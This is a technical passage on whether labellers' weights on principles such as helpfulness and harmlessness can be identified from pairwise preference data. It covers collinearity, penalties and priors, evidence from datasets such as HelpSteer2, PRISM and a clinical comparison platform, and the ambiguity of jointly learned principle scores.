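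If both weights must be non-negative, the identified set is the ray of vectors (2 + t, 1 + 2t) with t ≥ −0.5, which starts at (1.5, 0) and passes through (2, 1) and (3, 3). Helpfulness's share of the total weight is (2 + t) / (3 + 3t), which falls from 1 at t = −0.5 towards one third as t increases. All we can infer about the ratio is that a point of helpfulness is worth more than half a point of harmlessness.

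As with scores that have a fixed total, requiring the weights to sum to 1 does not identify them if the temperature is free. Weights of (1, 0) at temperature 2/3, (2/3, 1/3) at temperature 1/3 and (1/2, 1/2) at temperature 1/6 all give log-odds of 1.5 for d = (1, −0.5). Fixing the temperature at 1 as well leaves one solution, (4/3, −1/3), but its harmlessness weight has the wrong sign.

In the example, one score rises as the other falls. If the scores instead rise together, non-negative weights have an upper limit, but their shares can be even less certain. With d = (1, 0.5) in every comparison, the true weights (2, 1) give a gap of 2.5. The identified set is the line segment from (2.5, 0) to (0, 5), so helpfulness's share could be anything from 0 to 1.

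### Three or more principles

Collinearity between two principles does not necessarily prevent the weight on a third from being identified. If the dataset also contains comparisons in which only concision differs, with d = (0, 0, 1), the unidentified direction becomes (1, 2, 0). Moving along this direction does not change the weight on concision, because the last entry is zero. In general, a weight is identifiable if and only if its entry is zero in every unidentified direction.

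Correlations between pairs of principles are not enough to detect collinearity. Suppose a judge scores helpfulness, correctness and overall quality, and overall quality is the sum of the other two. If the differences in helpfulness and correctness are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each has a correlation of only 0.71 with the difference in overall quality. But (1, 1, −1) is an unidentified direction, so a labeller who cares only about overall quality, with weights (0, 0, 1), has the same choice probabilities as one who cares only about helpfulness and correctness, with weights (1, 1, 0).

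### Nearly collinear scores

An AI judge's scores are rarely exactly collinear, if only because the judge is inconsistent. Score differences that are almost collinear make the weights identifiable but hard to estimate. The usual way to measure this is the Fisher information, which Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write for a linear reward as a sum over comparisons:

I = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

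Here p is the choice probability and d dᵀ is the matrix of products of pairs of entries of d. In large samples, the inverse of I gives the variances and covariances of the estimated weights. Each comparison adds information only along its own difference vector. For a given d, it adds the most when p is one half, and about 60% of that maximum when p is 0.82.

Suppose there are two principles whose differences have mean zero, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If the weights are small, most choice probabilities are close to one half, so p(1 − p) is about 1/4. With n comparisons, I is then approximately n/4 times the matrix with rows (1, ρ) and (ρ, 1). Inverting it gives these variances:

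- each weight: 4 / (n(1 − ρ²))
- the sum of the two weights: 8 / (n(1 + ρ))
- the difference between the two weights: 8 / (n(1 − ρ))

The table gives the corresponding standard errors for 1,000 comparisons.

| Correlation ρ | Each weight | Sum of weights | Difference between weights | Comparisons needed to estimate each weight as precisely as with ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 1,000 |
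| 0.9 | 0.145 | 0.065 | 0.283 | 5,300 |
| 0.99 | 0.448 | 0.063 | 0.894 | 50,300 |

The sum of the two weights becomes slightly easier to estimate as the correlation rises, because the same response scores higher on both principles in nearly every comparison. Suppose the true weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are both 0.3 and the correlation is 0.99. A typical 95% confidence interval for the sum runs from about 0.48 to 0.72, but the interval for each weight runs from about −0.6 to 1.2. In roughly a quarter of such datasets, the estimated weight on harmlessness would be negative. The estimated weight on helpfulness would then usually be too high by a similar amount, so the predictions would still be good.

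With more principles, collinearity multiplies the variance of an estimated weight by the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in one principle's differences that a linear combination of the other principles' differences explains. Suppose the judge scores overall quality as the sum of helpfulness and correctness plus a small error whose differences have a variance of 0.02. No two principles have a correlation above 0.71, but the variance inflation factor for overall quality is 101.

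The order of the responses can distort the correlation between two principles' score differences. Swapping the two responses reverses every sign in d but leaves d dᵀ unchanged, so the order does not affect the information. It does affect an ordinary correlation, which subtracts the average difference, because this average is usually not zero if the file always lists the chosen response first. If every difference vector were (1, −0.5), neither entry would vary and the ordinary correlation would be undefined, even though the differences are perfectly collinear. Researchers can avoid this by randomising the order or by calculating the correlation without subtracting the average.

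Bower and Balzano cover both exact and near collinearity with the smallest eigenvalue of the average of d dᵀ, which measures how much the difference vectors vary in the direction where they vary least. This eigenvalue is positive if and only if the weights are identifiable, and in the two-principle example it equals 1 − ρ when ρ is positive. Their upper bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so the bound is 100 times as large at a correlation of 0.99 as at zero. This overstates the effect of correlation, since the standard error of each weight is only about seven times as large.

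The problem also arises without binary choices. In *How do you know you won't like it*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) model a consumer who learns their own tastes from bundles of goods and observes the utility of each bundle as a number plus noise. If the same goods keep appearing together, new experiences are largely redundant and the consumer learns slowly. Comparisons are similarly redundant when principle scores are highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.99, one comparison with d = (1, −1) gives as much information about the difference between the weights as 200 typical comparisons.

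### Differences within pairs and scores across responses

Choice probabilities depend only on score differences within pairs, so correlations between principle scores across all the responses in a dataset can be a misleading check for collinearity. The table shows two small datasets with scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Dataset | Prompt | Response A | Response B | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
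| 1 | First | (8, 8) | (7, 8) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | Second | (2, 3) | (2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | First | (6, 5) | (5, 5.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| 2 | Second | (5, 4.5) | (4, 5) | (1, −0.5) |

In dataset 1, the scores on the two principles have a correlation of 0.98 across the four responses, because both responses to the first prompt are good and both responses to the second are poor. But the difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both weights are identifiable. In dataset 2, the scores have a correlation of zero, but both difference vectors are (1, −0.5), so neither weight is identifiable.

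The two correlations can differ because scores vary between prompts as well as within them. A prompt that asks for something dangerous may lower the helpfulness and harmlessness of every response, and this shared shift cancels when labellers compare two responses to the same prompt. Zhu and colleagues give a smaller example, in which two responses to one prompt have scores (1, 1) and (1, 0). The scores span both dimensions, but their difference is (0, 1), so the data contain no information about the first weight.

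### Repeated and paraphrased principles

Collinearity also arises when a list contains the same principle twice in different words. Suppose a labeller gives courtesy a weight of 2, and the list includes both "be polite" and "be courteous". If the judge always scores the two identically, only the sum of their weights is identifiable, so weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) would all fit the preferences equally well.

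Splitting a principle's weight among paraphrases can make the principle look less important than it is. If helpfulness has a weight of 1.5 and the fit divides courtesy's total weight of 2 evenly among its paraphrases, helpfulness has the highest individual weight, although courtesy counts for more. With four paraphrases, each would have a weight of only 0.5.

Language models can produce such repetition when they write grading criteria. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has models write criteria from the perspectives of several roles, and reports that they sometimes write identical ones. The method removes exact duplicates because they might otherwise count several times. It keeps paraphrases because agreement between roles can indicate that a criterion is important.

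*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a training method that randomly leaves out some of the criteria. If three criteria repeat one requirement and the method drops each independently with probability 0.3, the requirement disappears completely only 2.7% of the time. If the method instead drops the three as a group, the requirement disappears 30% of the time.

In both of these methods, the criteria determine the reward, so repeating a requirement increases its influence. When researchers infer weights from choices, repeating a requirement leaves its total influence unchanged and divides it between the copies. Grouping can help here too, because the total weight of a group of duplicates is identifiable even if the individual weights are not. The scores must be in the same units, though, because if the scale for "be courteous" were twice as long, the identifiable combination would be w₁ + 2w₂ rather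 than w₁ + w₂.

Paraphrases with slightly different scores are harder to interpret. An inconsistent judge might give a response 4 for politeness and 3 for courtesy, and the difference vectors could then span the whole space, even though the two scores differ only because of the judge's errors. The fit would tend to give more weight to whichever wording the judge scores more reliably, which has nothing to do with the labeller's values.

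*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted 87 attribute weights to the choices of each of 21 AI judges, using 50,013 pairs of responses. Some of the attributes have related meanings, such as factual accuracy, final-answer correctness and hallucination rate. Even so, the weights were similar when fitted to separate halves of the data, with reliabilities of 0.911 to 0.986 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Severe near-collinearity would tend to make the two sets of weights disagree in a fit without a penalty on large weights, so this agreement is some evidence that the estimates are precise. But a penalty could produce the same agreement even if some weights were not identifiable, for example by dividing the weight evenly between two duplicate attributes in both halves.

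### Penalties, priors and sign constraints

Fitting software usually returns a single weight vector even when many fit equally well, partly because researchers often add a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values. With ample data and a weak penalty, the fit matches the choice probabilities almost exactly, and the penalty determines which of the matching weight vectors the software returns. The table shows the results for the running example when every difference vector is a multiple of (1, −0.5) and the true weights are (2, 1).

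| Rule | Weights returned |
|---|---|
| Ridge | (1.2, −0.6) |
| Ridge, with harmlessness scored on a scale twice as long | (0.75, −1.5) in the original units |
| Ridge, penalising distance from (1, 1) instead of from zero | (1.8, 0.6) |
| Lasso | (1.5, 0) |
| Ridge, with non-negative weights | (1.5, 0) |

All five satisfy w₁ − 0.5w₂ = 1.5, so they predict the same choices for these pairs. The ordinary ridge estimate always lies in the span of the difference vectors, so here it is a multiple of (1, −0.5). It therefore gives harmlessness a negative weight even though the labeller values harmlessness. Changing the units also does more than convert the estimate to the new units, because the penalty sums the squared weights as if they all had the same units.

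A Bayesian prior has a similar effect. Suppose the two weights have independent normal priors, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With unlimited data, the posterior mean is (1.2, −0.6), the same as the ridge estimate, but the standard deviation for the harmlessness weight falls only from 1 to 0.89. The data determine w₁ − 0.5w₂ exactly, so the remaining uncertainty lies along the unidentified direction (1, 2) and comes entirely from the prior.

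In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Given the part of the weights that lies in the span, the rest has the same probability distribution after we observe the choices as it had under the prior. The choices can still change our beliefs about the rest indirectly if the prior links the two parts. For example, if we already believe that the harmlessness weight cannot be negative, learning that w₁ − 0.5w₂ = 1.5 rules out helpfulness weights below 1.5.

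A prior can also hide the problem in the software's output. In the running example, the Fisher information matrix has no inverse, so the usual formula gives no standard errors. Shen, Sun and Ton's Bayesian method for choosing comparisons adds the prior's contribution to this matrix, so its determinant cannot be zero. The same addition would let the software report a finite standard error for each weight, but all the information along (1, 2) would come from the prior, however many comparisons were collected.

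*Scoring Without the Engine* (2026) describes this kind of selection in a related problem. The paper calibrates eleven weights in a score for online content against only five reference results, and calls the ambiguity "structural rather than a sample-size accident". For one feature, quotable density, only weights between 0.12 and 0.16 were acceptable. For some other features, the fit hardly changed as the weight varied, and the published weights came from the starting values towards which ridge regression pulled them. The paper reports a range for each weight, so readers can see which ones the evidence supports.

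Some methods set weights without using preferences. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one that calculates weights from the covariances between criteria, after a transformation that makes the criteria uncorrelated. This may be a sensible way to combine overlapping criteria, but the weights do not estimate what labellers value. The paper's proof also assumes that the covariance matrix is invertible, which is false if two criteria are exact duplicates.

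Assuming that only a few principles matter can sometimes identify the weights, if the assumption is true. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rankings in which many measured characteristics could matter but only a few do. Its condition for identifiability uses the Kruskal rank of a matrix, the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. In the simpler model here, suppose at most s principles have nonzero weights. Two such weight vectors can differ in at most 2s entries, so the weights are identifiable if the matrix of difference vectors has a Kruskal rank of at least 2s.

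In the overall-quality example, any two columns are linearly independent but all three are not, so the Kruskal rank is 2. If we assume that only one principle has nonzero weight, we can identify it from the choices. This assumption rules out weights of (1, 1, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 1). It does not help with duplicate principles, because two identical columns have a Kruskal rank of 1. In the running example, the columns are proportional, so (1.5, 0) and (0, −3) both fit the choices using only one principle. If we also assume that the weights are non-negative, only (1.5, 0) remains, which is wrong because the labeller cares about both principles.

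### What the error bound leaves uncontrolled

The error bound of Zhu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, concerns the distance between the estimated weights ŵ and the true weights w. With k weights and n comparisons, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ, under some regularity conditions:

‖ŵ − w‖_Σ ≤ C √((k + log(1/δ)) / n)

C is a constant, and Σ is the average of d dᵀ over the comparisons in the dataset. For any error vector v, ‖v‖_Σ² is the average of (v · d)². The left side is therefore the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gaps for the pairs that labellers compared.

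This measure is a semi-norm, so it can be zero even when the error vector is not. In the running example, an estimate of (102, 201) has an error of (100, 200), but the semi-norm of this error is zero because (100, 200) is orthogonal to every difference vector. When two principles are nearly collinear, the semi-norm of a nonzero error is positive but can be small. If the correlation is 0.99 and the estimate is 1 too high for one weight and 1 too low for the other, the semi-norm is 0.14, compared with 1.41 if the scores are uncorrelated.

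The detailed version of the result also covers a measure that is never zero for a nonzero error. It adds λ times the identity matrix to Σ, where λ is a positive number, and assumes that the length of the true weight vector is at most B. The bound becomes

C √((k + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

where γ depends on the limits on the scores and weights. For an error v in an unidentified direction, the new measure is √λ times the length of v. Dividing both sides by √λ gives

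length of v ≤ C √((k + log(1/δ)) / (γ²nλ) + B²)

The right side never falls below CB, however large n is. Along an unidentified direction, the bound therefore gives only a multiple of B, the limit that the researchers assumed.

The bound is still useful for predicting choices within pairs like those in the dataset. It doesn't guarantee accuracy on new pairs whose difference vectors lie outside the span, where the fitted reward could even favour the wrong response. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source has the same limitation. In the running example, weights of (2, 1), (3, 3) and (102, 201) would all have the same held-out accuracy.

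Cao and colleagues found that better predictions need not mean more accurate weights in practice either. When they gave one AI judge a written list of criteria, its choices agreed more often with a set of reference labels, but the weights fitted to its choices became less similar to those fitted to the reference labels.

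## Evidence from real preference datasets

Most published correlations between principle scores use raw scores across all the responses in a dataset, but identifying the weights depends on the score differences within pairs. Studies that fit weights to real data estimate them fairly precisely for large groups of people but very imprecisely for individuals.

### Correlations between attribute ratings

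*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of 21,362 responses on five attributes, each scored from 0 to 4. The table shows how strongly the other four attributes correlate with helpfulness in this dataset and in the earlier *HelpSteer* (2023).

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
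| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

These correlations are all between raw scores, and their implications for pairs depend on how much of the variation comes from the prompts. Suppose half the variance of every score comes from differences between prompts, and half from differences between responses to the same prompt. The raw correlation is then the average of the between-prompt and within-pair correlations. For correctness in HelpSteer2, the within-pair correlation with helpfulness would be at least 0.89, so the variance inflation factor would be at least 4.7. For verbosity, the within-pair correlation could be anything from −0.88 to 1. A high raw correlation is therefore some evidence of collinearity, but a low one is little evidence against it.

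The correlations also depend on which models wrote the responses. *HelpSteer2* attributes the lower figure for coherence to stronger models, which almost always wrote coherent responses. Noise in the ratings lowers the correlations, and annotators agreed much less about coherence and complexity than about helpfulness and correctness. An annotator's overall impression of a response can influence all five ratings, which raises the correlations.

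The 0.94 figure may partly reflect what annotators mean by helpfulness. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extracted 1,414 distinct principles from written feedback on AI responses, but excluded helpfulness because it was an overall verdict. An overall verdict in a list of principles can absorb the weight of the others, like the overall-quality score discussed earlier.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated both responses to a prompt, then said which was better and by how much. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. This correlation relates one attribute to the choice, so it does not show how far two attributes vary together. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the scores did not capture everything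 that affected their preferences.

Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* also recorded whether each response had particular faults, such as incorrect or missing information. These labels would allow a within-pair calculation, but *RLBFF* notes that the public dataset does not include them.

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored 255,864 responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. These criteria probably overlap somewhat, because *UltraFeedback* (2023) defines helpfulness partly as giving accurate information. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) averages the four scores. If researchers generated choices from this average, the true weights would be equal, and they could test whether a fitting method recovers equal weights.

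### The sign for helpfulness and harmlessness

Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset has two halves. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), in one half, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other half, they tried to elicit harmful responses and chose the more harmful one, with instructions to ignore everything else. No pair is labeled for both helpfulness and harmfulness, so the labels alone can't be used to estimate how the two correlate within pairs.

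Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) provides indirect evidence of a negative correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness. Preference models trained on only the helpfulness data or only the harmlessness data did "significantly worse than chance" when tested on the other. A model trained on helpfulness therefore tended to favour the response labellers had judged more harmful. This suggests that the two principles conflict within pairs when the user is trying to elicit harm, although the helpfulness scores for these pairs are a model's extrapolations.

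Helpfulness and harmlessness may agree on other prompts. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on each objective. The helpfulness-trained models did better on standard tests of helpfulness, but the harmlessness-trained models did better on tests that penalise misleading answers that seem helpful, such as tests of factuality and precise instruction-following. The sign of the correlation may therefore depend on the mix of prompts.

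*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) has separate helpfulness and harmlessness preferences for the same pairs of responses, so researchers can count how often both principles favour the same response, which gives the sign of the association within pairs. *Safe RLHF* (2023) also collected the two judgements separately, and found that crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The lower agreement is consistent with people weighing the principles differently, but it could also mean that weighing them is difficult.

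Researchers can also split harmlessness into narrower principles. In *SafeSora* (2024), a dataset of AI-generated videos, every pairwise correlation between twelve harm categories was below 0.5. These correlations are between raw labels, and several categories together could still be collinear.

### Clinicians' choices and safety scores

Medical data gives more direct evidence about score differences within pairs. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu et al., 2026) analyses 26,804 comparisons from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians choose between two answers to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them. More than 700 clinicians from over 28 countries evaluated 13 language models. They also scored answers from −2 to 2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, where a negative score means a clinically significant problem. In 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who made the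 choice also scored both answers, though some of these comparisons lack scores on some criteria. The table shows how the chosen answer scored relative to the rejected one.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
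| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

In Elhassan and colleagues' data, clinicians chose the more harmless answer 93% of the time when the harmlessness scores differed, and the more accurate answer 97% of the time when the accuracy scores differed. This agreement may be somewhat inflated because the same person scored the answers and chose between them. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, and emphasise that the chosen answer was no more harmless than the other in 46% of comparisons. In 19.8%, it was no better on any of the criteria. Most of these cases are ties, and ties on harmlessness provide no direct information about its weight.

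The paper also ranks the models by how often clinicians preferred them. The top model had harmful content in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second-ranked model. This comparison is weak evidence about what clinicians value, because the models answered different sets of questions, some of them harder.

To find out what drives the choices, the researchers fitted logistic regressions to the score differences, which amounts to a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. They measured fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that predicts no better than a coin toss and approaches 1 for perfect prediction. The pseudo-R² was 0.551 for harmlessness and accuracy together, 0.588 for surface features (length and the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness), and 0.731 for all the features together.

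The paper converts the separate figures into shares of 48% for safety and 52% for surface features. However, the two figures sum to 1.14, well above the combined 0.731, so the two groups of features explain many of the same choices. Adding the safety scores to the surface features improves the fit by about 0.14, and adding the surface features to the safety scores improves it by 0.18. The rest of the combined 0.731 could be credited to either group. These fits do not show how much clarity clinicians would give up for a safer answer. The paper's bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, are for the models' ranks and not for the weights.

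The overlap between criteria differs greatly between specialties. In pathology, 31.2% of answers failed on harmlessness, 36.2% on accuracy, and 38.2% on at least one. If these percentages refer to the same answers, about 29% failed on both, compared with 11% if the failures were independent. For interpreting electrocardiograms, the same calculation gives 21% failing on both, the rate expected under independence. These are again raw scores, but they suggest that researchers could separate the two weights more easily in some specialties than in others.

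### Variance inflation and intervals for fitted weights

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports both variance inflation and intervals for weights. The study uses PRISM, a public dataset in which people from more than 70 countries talked to language models and rated their responses. A text classifier scored each response on attributes such as reasoning, nuance, curiosity and toxicity. The variance inflation factors were high for reasoning and nuance, whose scores had a correlation of about 0.9. The researchers solved this problem by multiplying the two scores into a single variable, but the fitted coefficient therefore doesn't give a separate weight for either attribute.

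The remaining estimates look precise, but two of them change sign depending on which outcome is predicted. The table shows the coefficients for predicting which response got the highest rating in a conversation and for predicting the logarithm of the rating.

| Attribute | Highest-rated response | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.19) | 1.22 (1.15 to 1.29) |
| Curiosity | 0.32 (0.18 to 0.47) | −0.16 (−0.23 to −0.09) |
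| Toxicity | 0.73 (0.26 to 1.20) | −0.66 (−0.87 to −0.46) |

The paper calls these 95% intervals, but they extend only about 1.65 standard errors on each side, which corresponds to 90%. Intervals widened to 95% would still exclude zero. Both signs for toxicity could be correct if toxic responses divide opinion, often winning but sometimes getting extremely low ratings, which the logarithm emphasises. A narrow interval therefore does not guarantee that a weight describes people's preferences in general.

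Work on other kinds of text shows how much variance inflation depends on the choice of attributes. *Persuasion Index* (2026) scores arguments on 15 dimensions, whose median variance inflation factor is 3.4. The factor for style is 27.4, which makes the standard error of style's coefficient about five times as large as it would be without collinearity. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of interview answers, uses attributes that were meant to be distinct and reports low factors. Relevance to the research question was the strongest predictor of quality in that study, even when the researchers changed the AI judge or its prompt.

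### Weights for individual people

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, also used PRISM, but asked whether each person has stable weights and whether these match the person's stated priorities. The 1,396 participants in their sample first rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, safety and helpfulness, then had a median of six conversations each. At the start of a conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated answers.

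The researchers calculated twelve features from the text of each response. They designed seven to match attributes in the survey, for example by counting cautionary phrases as a measure of safety. The other five were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusal or disclaimer language. They then fitted a weighted sum of the features to the ratings, with a separate constant for each conversation to absorb any shift that depends only on the prompt. Ratings measure how much better one response is than another, so each comparison gives more information than a single choice.

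The weights estimated from all participants together were precise. An increase of one standard deviation in length raised the rating by 5.56 points, with a standard error of 0.31. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points and refusal language subtracted 2.14. Cautionary phrases had almost no effect, although participants rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

The weights for individuals were hardly reproducible. The researchers randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights from each half. The correlation between the two estimates averaged 0.021, and no feature had a correlation above 0.05. The weights of the AI judges in *JudgeProfile* were far more reproducible, but each judge had compared tens of thousands of pairs.

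Participants also rated how important each attribute had been in their choice of the best response. These ratings correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 between halves. Some of this consistency comes from people who rate every attribute as important, and the correlations for relative importance were lower, at 0.29 to 0.54. The ratings are not a substitute for weights, because they were closely related to how well participants thought the response performed on each attribute but only weakly related to the measured features.

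Knowing more about a person also did little to help predict their preferences. A model with the same weights for everyone correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs in held-out conversations. The most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and weights estimated from the person's other conversations did not raise it at all. Replacing the linear model with a more flexible one, without any personal information, added 1.11 points.

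### Why individual weights are hard to reproduce

The low correlation between halves could have at least four explanations: the histories are too short, people have no stable weights, the features are collinear, or they are the wrong features. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested the first by simulating ratings for the same participants and responses, with stable differences of known size between people. The table shows the correlation between halves, averaged over the twelve features.

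| Stable differences between people | Average correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| None (simulated) | 0.001 |
| As large as estimated from the data (simulated) | 0.020 |
| Twice as large (simulated) | 0.058 |
| Real data | 0.021 |

Short histories are therefore enough to explain the low correlation, so it is not evidence that people lack stable weights. For length, the correlation was 0.044 in a simulation where people's weights differed by the estimated amount. By the standard formula for how reliability grows with the amount of data, estimating the weight on length with a reliability of 0.8 would take roughly 250 conversations per person. Methods that assume people share a few common patterns of preference might need fewer.

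These simulations do not rule out that people have no stable differences, since correlations this small vary considerably by chance. However, a separate model that estimates how much weights vary between people and across one person's conversations found stable differences for five of the twelve features. For length, the standard deviation between people was 0.17, compared with an average weight of 0.23 in the same units. The test statistic was 103, while the largest value in 100 simulated datasets without stable differences was 5.7. A method with weaker assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the result for length, but people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later, which also suggests a stable difference.

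Other weights may be less stable. The weight on relevance to the prompt varied between conversations but hardly at all between people. Judgements of harm can also be inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators rated the harmfulness of pairs of prompts that should have received similar ratings, but the two ratings differed excessively in 16.7% of responses.

The recovery simulations use the real responses, so they reproduce any collinearity among the features and cannot isolate its effect. For an individual, collinearity comes partly from having a short history. Half of a typical history is three conversations with four responses each, which gives only nine independent difference vectors, too few to span twelve dimensions. Across all participants, the problem seems milder. The survey-based features alone raised the explained share of variation within conversations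 by 3.1 percentage points, the other five alone by 3.6, and all twelve together by 6.1, so the two groups overlap little. The paper does not report variance inflation factors, which would show whether features overlap within each group.

The simulations also assume that the twelve features are the right ones, and there is evidence that some are not. The count of cautionary phrases was almost unrelated to how safe participants thought a response was, and only two of the seven survey-based features were clearly related to the attribute they were meant to measure. Participants who said an attribute was important did not, on average, give more weight to the matching text feature, but they did rate models higher when other participants had judged those models strong on that attribute.

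This suggests that people's priorities affect their ratings in ways that the text features miss. However, other participants' judgements cannot easily replace those features, because the seven attributes had a mean correlation of 0.92 with one another when the researchers averaged the judgements for each of the 21 models. The link with stated priorities weakened, but did not disappear, after the researchers removed what the attributes had in common.

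## Principle scores learned together with the weights

The text features in the PRISM study did not capture everything participants cared about. Developers can avoid choosing features in advance by having a model learn both the principle scores and each person's weights from the choices. This creates a new ambiguity, because many different sets of scores and weights give exactly the same predictions.

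### Mixing the columns

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents a typical method. A pretrained reward model turns each prompt and response into an embedding e, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. LoRe learns a matrix V with a small number of columns, K. Each column is a direction in the embedding space, and its dot product with the embedding gives one learned score. Everyone shares the same V, but person u has their own weights w_u, so their reward is

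r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · Vw_u

LoRe fits V and the weights together under the Bradley-Terry model. For a new person, it keeps V fixed and estimates only the K weights, so a few comparisons may be enough.

Let R be any invertible matrix with K rows and K columns. If we replace V with VR and every person's weights w_u with R⁻¹w_u, the product of the two doesn't change:

(VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = V(RR⁻¹)w_u = Vw_u

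Every reward and choice probability therefore stays the same. Suppose the two columns of V measure helpfulness and harmlessness. If R has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the new columns measure helpfulness plus harmlessness and helpfulness minus harmlessness. The table shows what happens to two people's weights and to the comparison between A and B in the running example.

| | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Sum and difference |
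|---|---|---|
| Difference vector | (1, −0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Weights of person 1 | (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Reward advantage of A for person 1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 |
| Weights of person 2 | (1, 3) | (2, −1) |
| Reward advantage of A for person 2 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

Someone who read responses that score high on the new columns might name them "overall quality" and "willingness to help with risky requests", which are as plausible as the original names. More comparisons would not help us choose between the two versions, because the substitution works for every possible embedding. By contrast, a comparison in a new direction can resolve collinearity among given scores.

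The data can determine at most each person's total reward direction, Vw_u, and the space spanned by the columns of V. Even this requires embedding differences that vary in enough directions and people whose weights differ enough. If everyone had weights of (2, 1), the data would determine only one direction, and the rest of the space would be arbitrary. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves a related result for people whose rewards depend on different sets of hidden variables. Under its assumptions, the variables that matter to everyone can be recovered as a group, but only up to an invertible transformation that may mix them.

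With a single column, R is a nonzero number, so only the scale and sign are ambiguous. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies this case, in which several experts judge by the same reward and each has a trust weight that is negative if they tend to choose the worse option. Flipping the signs of the reward and every trust weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In practice, the reward's starting values determine which of the two solutions training reaches.

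*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of model as LoRe but doesn't restrict the weights. It interprets each learned column as a criterion that people use and each weight as how much a person values that criterion. The example shows that this interpretation needs a further assumption to single out one set of columns.

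### Non-negative weights that sum to one

LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. This rules out some mixtures but leaves infinitely many. The table shows three pairs of columns that give two people the same rewards.

| First column | Second column | Weights of person 1 | Weights of person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
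| 0.8 helpfulness + 0.2 harmlessness | 0.3 helpfulness + 0.7 harmlessness | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| 1.5 helpfulness − 0.5 harmlessness | 1.5 harmlessness − 0.5 helpfulness | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.45, 0.55) |

The two people seem to have nearly opposite priorities in the second row and similar ones in the third. Each person's reward direction is a weighted average of the columns, so it lies on the line segment between them. If the columns move further apart along the same line, both reward directions still lie between them, so the reward directions don't determine the columns. Abdolali and Gillis (2020) make the same point about the general problem in *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, writing that it "never has a unique solution" without additional constraints.

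They also describe conditions that make the columns unique, apart from their order. The simplest is that, for each column, at least one person cares about nothing else. A weaker condition, that the people's weights are "sufficiently scattered", is enough if the method also picks the columns that enclose the smallest possible volume, as *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) also explains. Picking the smallest volume would fail for the two people in the table. The smallest segment that contains their overall rewards has one person's rewards at each end, so the method would incorrectly return those rewards as the two principles.

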